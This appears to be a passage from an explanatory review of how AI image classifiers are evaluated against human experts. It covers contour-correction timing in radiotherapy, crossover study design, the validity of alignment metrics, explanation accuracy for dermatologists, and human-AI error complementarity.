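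*Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images* (2021) used a model that passed uncertain cases to people. On new photographs from a national park in Mozambique, it passed on 21.3 per cent. Two experts checked 1,000 of the labels the model had accepted without human review and agreed with 88.6 per cent of them. If that sample was typical, about 9 per cent of all the new photographs received a wrong label that nobody would correct. An error rate that may be tolerable in a survey of animal populations would be too high in a melanoma clinic.

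### Which overlap scores predict editing time?

Researchers have studied correction time most directly in radiotherapy planning, where doctors outline organs on a scan so that the radiation beam can avoid them. There, researchers can directly test whether agreement scores predict how much work correction takes, although outlining organs differs from classifying whole images.

In *Evaluation of measures for assessing time-saving* (2020), Vaassen, Hazelaar and colleagues timed the correction of automatic outlines for 20 lung cancer patients. They introduced a score called added path length, which is the length of the corrected outline that was not already in the automatic one. They compared it with ordinary Dice, a version of Dice for the outlines' surfaces, and the Hausdorff distance, which measures the gap between two outlines where they are farthest apart.

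| Score | Correlation with editing time | Correlation with share of time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Added path length | 0.87 | −0.38 |
| Surface Dice | −0.69 | 0.57 |
| Hausdorff distance | 0.64 | −0.64 |
| Dice | −0.32 | 0.44 |

Dice predicts editing time poorly because it measures area or volume, while the doctor redraws edges. An outline that is slightly too large all the way round can have a high Dice score and still need to be completely redrawn. Added path length measures how much of the edge has to be redrawn. It predicts the share of time saved less well than it predicts editing time, probably because an organ with a long edge also takes longer to draw from scratch.

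Kiser, Barman and colleagues (2021), in *Novel Autosegmentation Spatial Similarity Metrics Capture the Time Required to Correct Segmentations*, repeated the test on 329 chest scans, all corrected by one medical student. Correction time had a correlation of 0.69 with added path length and −0.25 with Dice. Fluid around the lungs made the automatic outlines significantly less accurate, but the median correction took 19.1 minutes with fluid and 18.7 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

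Even the better scores may not predict how long doctors take to correct a model's outlines. In *Implementation and clinical evaluation of an in-house thoracic auto-segmentation model*, Delopoulos, Marschner and colleagues (2025) compared 11 patients for whom doctors corrected the model's outlines with 11 others for whom they drew outlines by hand. The median total time was about 25 minutes by hand and 12.5 with the model, not counting some 3 minutes for running the models and transferring files. Most of the time saved was on the lungs. The windpipe and gullet took slightly longer with the model, but the difference was not statistically significant. For most organs, no score reliably predicted correction time, but with so few patients the study could have detected only a strong relationship. Delopoulos and colleagues suggest that doctors may spend longer on small errors close to the tumour,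 where errors matter more for treatment.

In *A clinical evaluation of the performance of five commercial artificial intelligence contouring*, correcting an outline took from no time for the lens of the eye to 206 seconds for the bowels, about as long as drawing the bowels by hand. Showing doctors where a model is unsure may speed up corrections. *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation* (2025) reports that editing times were 14 to 33 per cent shorter for three oncologists when they had maps of the model's uncertainty, while a fourth estimated no change. The oncologists received the maps in the second step of the study, so practice could explain part of the gain.

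According to *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026), studies of newer outlining models that respond to prompts or combine images with language have so far rarely reported correction time.

### Designing a fair comparison

In *Artificial intelligence–assisted cancer diagnosis improves the efficiency of pathologists in prostatic biopsies*, four pathologists read every case first without AI, then with it at least two weeks later. They also used different viewing software the second time. Any gain in speed could come from the AI, practice, memory of striking cases or the change in software.

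A crossover design, in which every expert reads every case both ways, avoids most of these problems. With our 200 lesions, it would work like this:

1. Split the lesions at random into two sets, making sure that both contain some that the model gets wrong.
2. Have each dermatologist read one set with the model and the other without it, in random order.
3. Wait several weeks, so that they forget the lesions. Researchers call this a washout period.
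4. Repeat the readings with the sets swapped.
5. Compare both time and accuracy, separately for lesions that the model got right and wrong.

Kim and colleagues used much the same design, with an average gap of 45 days. *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* reports a large crossover, with 61 readers from 53 centres.

The analysis also has to allow for slow readers and hard cases. One suitable model is

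log(tᵢⱼ) = μ + βx + rᵢ + cⱼ + error

where tᵢⱼ is the time reader i spends on case j, μ is the overall average, x is 1 with the model's help and 0 without it, and rᵢ and cⱼ allow for the speed of each reader and the difficulty of each case. If β is −0.22, readings with the model take e^−0.22 = 0.80 times as long, a saving of 20 per cent. The logarithm keeps a few very long readings from dominating the result. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, for example, the unaided readings had a median of 6 seconds but a mean of 28.

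The benefit can also differ between readers. In the same ultrasound study, one reader's median time fell from 9 to 3 seconds, while two others saved no time. The model should therefore include a separate β for each reader, and the margin of error should depend on the number of readers as well as the number of readings. Kim and colleagues based their sample size on 360 readings, but these came from only nine readers.

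Adding known errors makes a study's average time unrealistic, though researchers can adjust for this. With the times from the break-even example, a careful dermatologist would average 41 seconds per lesion on a study set where the model is wrong on 30 per cent of lesions, and 27 seconds at a clinic where it is wrong on 10 per cent. The adjustment assumes that people check just as carefully when errors are rare. If they check less, they will finish sooner than predicted and miss more of the model's mistakes.

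## How do we know that an alignment score measures anything?

In the radiotherapy studies, ordinary Dice was a poor predictor of how long doctors spent correcting an outline. Researchers discovered this only because they timed the corrections. Other alignment scores need similar checks, because a formula can produce a number that doesn't measure anything.

A useful score should pass four tests. It should be repeatable, so a model with an error consistency of 0.31 on one set of lesions should score about the same on another set from the same clinic. It should agree with other measures of the same thing, so heat maps that match the regions dermatologists draw should also match the areas dermatologists look at while naming a finding. It should detect a match or mismatch that researchers have built in, such as a classifier's known reliance on a planted blue dot. And it should predict an outcome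 that matters, such as how many melanomas a dermatologist catches with the model's help.

Many scores fail the first test on small samples, as the wide intervals for error consistency showed. Most of the evidence on the other three tests comes from lay people or from comparisons between models, though one of the main studies tested dermatologists.

### Do the measures rank models in the same order?

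Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?*, examined whether different alignment measures rank models similarly. They took most of their measures from Brain-Score, the public ranking based on brain recordings and behaviour, and calculated the rank correlation between model scores for each pair of measures. Across the 80 models with scores on all 69 measures, the average correlation was only 0.198, and some pairs had negative correlations. Some models that looked very human-like on one measure were among the worst on another.

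Measures of behaviour mostly agreed with one another, especially when they used the same images. One exception was the match with people's odd-one-out choices, which correlated more with the match to V1, the first visual area of the cortex, than with other measures of behaviour.

Attention-map similarity, which compares a model's heat maps with the areas that crowd-workers marked as important, did not correlate significantly with any other measure. But this comparison covered only 42 models, and Ahlert and colleagues applied a strict correction for multiple tests, so a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to count as significant. They could easily have missed a weaker relationship.

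### Several kinds of alignment, or some bad measures?

Ahlert and colleagues argue that if all the measures are sound, alignment must have several dimensions. This is plausible because a skin classifier could make the same mistakes as dermatologists while relying on different parts of the lesion. Its score on a measure that compares mistakes should then differ from its score on one that compares the parts of the image used.

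The low correlations could also mean that some measures are unsound. If a heat-map method fails to show which parts of the input a network used, attention-map similarity partly measures the method's faults, and we wouldn't expect it to correlate strongly with other measures.

Random noise lowers correlations too:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

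If every measure had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2. Noise alone could reduce a perfect correlation to 0.2 only if the reliabilities were about 0.2, which seems too low for most of these measures. Noise probably explains some but not all of the disagreement.

The best way to decide between these readings is to compare measures meant to capture the same thing. If they agree with one another but not with measures of other things, alignment probably has several dimensions. If they disagree, at least one is faulty. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) made this comparison using three records of the parts of everyday photographs that people rely on. Scores based on two of these records correlated at 0.53 across models, much higher than the average in the 2024 study. This favours the view that alignment has several dimensions, although 0.53 is far from perfect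 agreement.

There seems to be no direct replication of the 2024 analysis on newer models, but two studies from 2026 are relevant. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) used two measures to compare a wide range of vision models with activity in the human visual cortex. The V-JEPA 2 family scored highest overall on both, but many very different models scored about equally well. When scores are that close, a little noise can change the ranking, which would also lower the correlation between measures.

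The other study found more agreement. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained networks to label images, to learn what images look like, or to do both in varying proportions. They tested the networks on six benchmarks covering similarity, glossiness, uncertainty, error consistency, reliance on shape and the parts of the image used. On every benchmark, the most human-like network had learned both tasks.

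That alone is weak evidence that the measures agree. They trained networks at 11 settings, and if the winner on each benchmark had been random, all six winners would have avoided the two extremes about 30 per cent of the time. But the winners were often close to an equal mix, which is less likely to be chance. The networks also differed in only one setting, so measures that respond to different properties could still agree about them. The models in the 2024 study differed in design, size and training data.

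### What happens when scores are averaged?

Brain-Score's overall score is the average of a model's behavioural and neural scores. Ahlert and colleagues found that the behavioural scores accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the overall score and the neural scores for 33 per cent. These percentages add up to more than 100 because the two overlap. The two best models overall ranked only 71st and 75th on the neural scores.

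This happens because a measure whose scores are more spread out has more influence on an average. Suppose three models score as follows.

| Model | Behavioural score | Neural score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The neural scores rank the models in the opposite order from the behavioural scores, but they don't affect the final ranking because their spread is only a tenth as large.

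One remedy is to rescale each measure to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before averaging. Another is to average each model's ranks. Either would produce a three-way tie in this example. On Brain-Score, rescaling changed the order only a little (a rank correlation of 0.92 with the original), while averaging ranks changed it a lot (0.47). But a model's rescaled score can change whenever someone adds another model, and ranks ignore how far apart the models are.

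None of these methods can determine how much each measure should count, because that depends on the purpose. If a skin classifier makes the same errors as dermatologists but its heat maps highlight rulers, averaging the two scores might make it look acceptable. Someone auditing it for shortcuts would need to see them separately.

### Do the scores match what people see?

Researchers can also check a computed score by asking people to judge the same thing. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) did this for a score that compares two networks. The features it compares come from sparse autoencoders, which break a network's representation down into thousands of features that ideally each respond to one recognisable thing, such as fur or wheels. The score estimates whether a feature in one network corresponds to its supposed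 partner in the other. One way is to train a simple classifier on a few features of the first network and test it on their partners in the second. If accuracy stays high, the features probably match.

Eight volunteers then judged the matches in 2,063 trials. In each trial, they saw the set of images that most strongly activated a feature in one network and chose which of two other sets looked more similar to it. One set came from the matched feature in the second network, and the other from a random feature in that network.

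| Features tested | Volunteers chose the partner (%) |
|---|---|
| From networks compared without any alignment training | 51.7 |
| Aligned by training, but with a low score | 58.6 |
| Aligned by training, with a high score | 66.5 |

Volunteers chose the partner significantly more often when the score was high, so the score captures something people can see. But the test included only features with extreme scores, for which the simple classifier's accuracy on the second network was either above 90 per cent or below 20 per cent. Even for the high-scoring features, volunteers picked the wrong set a third of the time, so the score is a weak guide to any single feature. The volunteers were colleagues and relatives of the researchers, and none of them compared a network with an expert.

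*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) examines which properties of a network predict whether people can understand its features. It analyses 13,400 responses from 377 lay participants about six networks. Participants studied examples of a feature, then either clicked where they expected it to appear in a new image or described it in words. The table shows how strongly four properties of the networks correlated with the clicking scores.

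| Property of the network | Correlation with clicking score |
|---|---|
| Features respond to small, confined areas | 0.91 |
| Matches people's broad similarity judgements (THINGS) | 0.84 |
| Relies on the same image regions as people | 0.14 |
| Matches people's fine-grained similarity judgements (NIGHTS) | −0.41 |

The alignment measures differed here too. The match with broad similarity judgements also predicted how well people described the features, while overlap with the image regions people use predicted neither result. With only six networks, a correlation has to be above about 0.8 to be statistically significant, so the study is weak evidence that overlap in image regions doesn't matter.

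People's confidence was also a poor guide. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, although its clicking score was the lowest of the six.

### A test with the answer removed

Colin and colleagues also checked an earlier method for measuring interpretability. In that method, people saw images that activated a feature strongly and images that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. The researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with images that revealed almost nothing about the feature. If the method worked as intended, people should then have been right half the time, by guessing.

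They were right 60.0 per cent of the time for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for the network ViT-B/32. They could apparently rule out one answer by working out what the feature was not. The earlier study had reported ResNet-50 as more interpretable, at 83 per cent compared with 80 for ViT-B/32. Relative to these new baselines, ViT-B/32 does better, scoring about 26 points above its baseline compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

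Colin and colleagues' conclusion that the ranking reverses depends on how we correct for chance. If we divide each network's lead over the baseline by the largest lead possible, as kappa does, ResNet-50 scores 23/40 and ViT-B/32 scores 26.4/46.4, both about 0.57. The control shows that the original difference was unreliable, but it doesn't establish which network is easier to understand.

### Do explanations help dermatologists?

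The most relevant evidence on practical benefit is the 2025 eye-tracking study *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. It used an improved version of the classifier that Chanda and colleagues had trained on dermatologists' annotations. Each of 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, half melanomas and half moles, first seeing only the classifier's diagnosis alongside each image. They then diagnosed the same images again, this time also seeing the classifier's reasons, with the relevant region marked.

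The dermatologists' balanced accuracy averaged 79.9 per cent in the first phase and 82.7 per cent in the second. The difference was statistically significant but small, equivalent to each dermatologist classifying less than half an additional image correctly. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. If accuracy were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 20 would occur about 8 per cent of the time. Among the 25 dermatologists who used a dedicated eye tracker instead of a webcam, the gain was 2.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

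The study's design makes it unclear what caused the gain. Everyone saw the explanations second, on images they had already diagnosed, and no comparison group saw the images twice without explanations. The researchers cite studies in which doctors seldom recognised medical images they had seen before, but those studies used radiology images. Dermatologists could also improve through practice with the task even if they did not remember the lesions. A crossover design, like the one used for timing studies, would separate the effect of explanations from the effect of a second look.

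The explanations may also have made the dermatologists more willing to accept the classifier's answer. In the gaze analysis, they agreed with the classifier in 644 of 753 readings without explanations and 658 of 753 with them. The classifier had a balanced accuracy of 86.5 per cent on the test set that supplied the images, so following it more often would tend to raise the dermatologists' accuracy even if they learned nothing from the explanations.

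In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave lay people help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The help improved their decisions. Adding explanations did not improve them further, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

The eye-tracking results are clearer. Without explanations, dermatologists made an average of 14.2 fixations when they agreed with the classifier and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the figures were 16.7 and 22.7. Disagreement was therefore associated with more visual work, as we would expect if a mismatch slows people down. Hard lesions could cause both the disagreement and the extra fixations, but difficulty, measured by how much the dermatologists disagreed with one another, correlated with fixations at only 0.14 in the first phase and 0.01 in the second.

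The study compared having explanations with having none. It did not vary how closely the explanations matched dermatologists' own reasons, so it doesn't show whether a higher alignment score would have led to a larger benefit.

### How accurate does an explanation have to be?

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the quality of the explanations in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. Their 200 participants, recruited online, saw wavy curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each curve's class depended on a short peak or valley, hidden among random ones of about the same size. A heat map marked part of the curve as important to the AI's decision. Depending on the group, 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the marked stretch covered the peak or valley that determined the class.

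Participants practiced on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more. Guessing would be right half the time. The second column below gives the overlap as IoU, for comparison with scores for medical heat maps.

| Overlap with the true region (%) | IoU | Correct predictions (%) | Participants who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 69.0 | 14 of 51 |
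| 85 | 0.74 | 62.5 | 17 of 51 |
| 70 | 0.54 | 54.4 | 4 of 50 |
| 55 | 0.38 | 52.5 | 2 of 48 |

Participants did significantly worse at 70 and 55 per cent than at 100. Baer and colleagues could rule out a further drop of 10 points or more between 70 and 55 per cent, which suggests a threshold below which explanations stop being useful. The data don't show exactly where that threshold lies, because the difference between 100 and 85 per cent could be anything from a drop of 15 points to a slight gain.

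Fully correct explanations did not guarantee understanding either. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 predicted at least 80 per cent of the answers correctly, but many others did little better than guessing. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. Participants' ratings of their own understanding were also unreliable. At 55 per cent overlap, 37 per cent said they understood how the AI worked, although the group as a whole did barely better than chance.

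A difference in heat-map overlap may therefore matter a lot in one range and not at all in another. The exact threshold is unlikely to apply to medicine. Baer and colleagues chose abstract curves so that prior knowledge wouldn't help, whereas a radiologist can often find a nodule even if the heat map is slightly off. They also review earlier experiments with images, in which higher faithfulness scores had no clear link with how well people predicted a model's answers or worked with the model. In some of those experiments, people could probably have done the task from the image alone.

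### Should a model make the same mistakes as the expert?

A model can't correct an expert's mistake if it makes the same one. In the running example for error consistency, the dermatologist got 180 of the 200 lesions right and the model got 160. If we could always choose the correct answer whenever either was right, the pair would fail only on the lesions that both got wrong.

| Error consistency | Lesions both got wrong | Best possible accuracy of the pair (%) |
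|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98 |
| 0.31 | 12 | 94 |
| 0.62 | 20 | 90 |

When error consistency is as high as these accuracies allow, the pair can do no better than the dermatologist alone. A developer who wants a second reader would therefore prefer low error consistency, provided the model is accurate enough.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out the benefit when there is no perfect referee and a statistical model combines the two judges' answers and confidence. If the judges are equally skilled and their underlying scores for each label correlate at ρ, combining them multiplies the strength of the signal relative to the noise by

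√(2 / (1 + ρ))

Using 4,800 photographs obscured by noise, they estimated ρ at about 0.7 between two people, 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks, and 0.4 between a person and a network. By this formula, adding a second person to the first would improve the signal by 8 per cent and adding a network of equal skill would improve it by 20 per cent, while a ρ of 1 would give no improvement.

The rule does not always hold when one judge is much weaker. Pairing a person with AlexNet, the least accurate kind of network in the comparison, did not always beat pairing two people. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derived a limit for methods that choose between two judges' answers by confidence. If each judge is right 80 per cent of the time, the pair can beat either one alone only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.8.

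Some medical results suggest that doctors and models complement each other. In *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures*, a study of hip X-rays, only 2 of 197 fractures were missed by both the radiologist and the AI. To catch the other 195, a hospital would have to act whenever either one reported a fracture, so it would also act on the false alarms of both. In *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection*, the radiologists and the model gave the same answer in 35 of 46 cases, and 33 of those answers were right. Rechecking only the 11 cases where they disagreed would have missed the two shared mistakes.

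Useful disagreements can also be rare. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* drew on mammograms from six centres and found few cancers on which the AI and the readers disagreed. Of the 11 selected cancers that the readers missed, 10 came from one centre, so the benefit of adding a model may depend heavily on where it is used.

Even when humans and models make different errors, people need a way to tell which answer is right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) tested this with judgements about AI safety, not images. Errors by groups of three people had a correlation of 0.41 with a model's errors, compared with 0.60 between two models. Always choosing the correct answer when either gave it would have produced 78 to 79 per cent accuracy with a group and a model, against 75 per cent with the two models. But practical methods for choosing between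 the group's answer and the model's did little better overall than the better of the two alone.

Working with a model can also make experts agree more. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, AI help raised agreement among the radiologists from 0.52 to 0.74 per examination. Readers who have seen the same AI output are less independent checks on one another, as were the sleep technicians who corrected the same computer draft.

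### The case for some agreement

One reply is that people ignore an AI they don't trust. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) built this into a mathematical model of a human-AI team in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* They assume that people follow their own judgement when confident and, when unsure, accept the AI's advice with a probability equal to the share of confident cases in which the AI agrees with them.

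Suppose a dermatologist is right about 60 per cent of the lesions she is unsure about, and an AI is right about 85 per cent of them. Suppose also that she follows its advice on these lesions as often as it agrees with her on the lesions she is confident about. If it agrees with her on 70 per cent of those, her accuracy on the lesions she is unsure about is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 77.5 per cent. If it agrees on 95 per cent, her accuracy rises to 83.8 per cent. But if training the AI to agree with her that often also cuts its own accuracy on the lesions she is unsure about to 70 per cent, hers falls to 69.5 per cent.

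Amin and colleagues propose using two AI models, one trained to agree with people where they are confident and one trained to be accurate where people are unsure. In simulated teams based on real data about people's accuracy and confidence with images, this raised accuracy by up to 9 per cent over a standard AI, but the result depends on the rule assumed for how people trust the AI. The proposal is also clearly dangerous in medicine, because if a dermatologist is confident that a melanoma is a mole, the first AI will tend to agree with her when a warning could save the patient.

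Agreement can also mislead people when they treat an AI's opinion as more independent of their own than it is, a mistake that *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses. A dermatologist makes this mistake if she becomes more certain because a model agrees with her, when both are relying on the same misleading patch of pigment. The more a person and an AI rely on the same information, the narrower the range of AI abilities for which the team can outperform either one alone.

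Closer alignment can therefore help or hurt, depending on what is aligned. A model that explains its diagnoses in dermatologists' terms is easier to check, and it can do so without making their mistakes. Matching dermatologists' errors has no similar benefit, except perhaps greater trust, so developers of diagnostic models have little reason to aim for it.

### When the score becomes the target

A score can stop being a good measurement once developers train models to raise it. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Training rewards anything that raises the score, including changes unrelated to what the score was meant to measure.

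Shape bias, a common measure of human-like vision, can be high even when a network misidentifies almost every picture. Researchers show a network cue-conflict pictures, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They discard every answer that matches neither and report the share of the rest that match the shape. People score about 96 per cent. On the standard set of 1,200 pictures, a network that gave 60 answers matching the shape, 2 matching the texture and 1,138 matching neither would score 97 per cent.

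Training can also improve one measure while making another worse. In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021), further training on altered images made a ResNet rely more on shape, which should have made it more human-like, but its error consistency with people fell. A vision transformer also came to rely more on shape, but its error consistency did not change significantly.

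Besides blurring images, Wolff and colleagues optimised error consistency directly by training a filter with 12,544 adjustable values to make OpenCLIP's pattern of right and wrong answers match people's. The filter reached an error consistency of 0.38, barely above the 0.37 from ordinary blur. They trained and tested it on the same images, fewer than 12,000 of them, because they wanted to know how high the score could go. The 0.38 therefore doesn't show how well the filter would do on new images.

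A third filter provides better evidence for Wolff and colleagues' explanation of why blur helps. They took it directly from measurements of human contrast sensitivity published in 1979, without adjusting it to raise the benchmark score, and it scored 0.365.

Training on human data can still produce real improvements. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) reviews attempts to fit networks to people's similarity judgements. Simple transformations made the networks worse at other tasks, but a later method that preserved the finer structure of the representation maintained or slightly improved performance on them. Other researchers found that networks trained on similarity judgements were better at counting objects and finding matching images, neither of which the training had directly rewarded.

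The clearest way to check whether training has aligned a network with people is to test it on a measure that the training didn't use. *Sparks of Explainability* did this with networks trained to rely on the image regions people use. Including these networks raised the correlations between all three records of human strategy, which suggests that the training carried over from one record to the others. However, a network could also improve on several records at once by favouring the centre of the image, where photographers tend to put objects and where the average map in one of the records is brightest.

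For a skin classifier trained on dermatologists' outlines, a suitable left-out measure would be its accuracy at a clinic that doesn't mark the skin.
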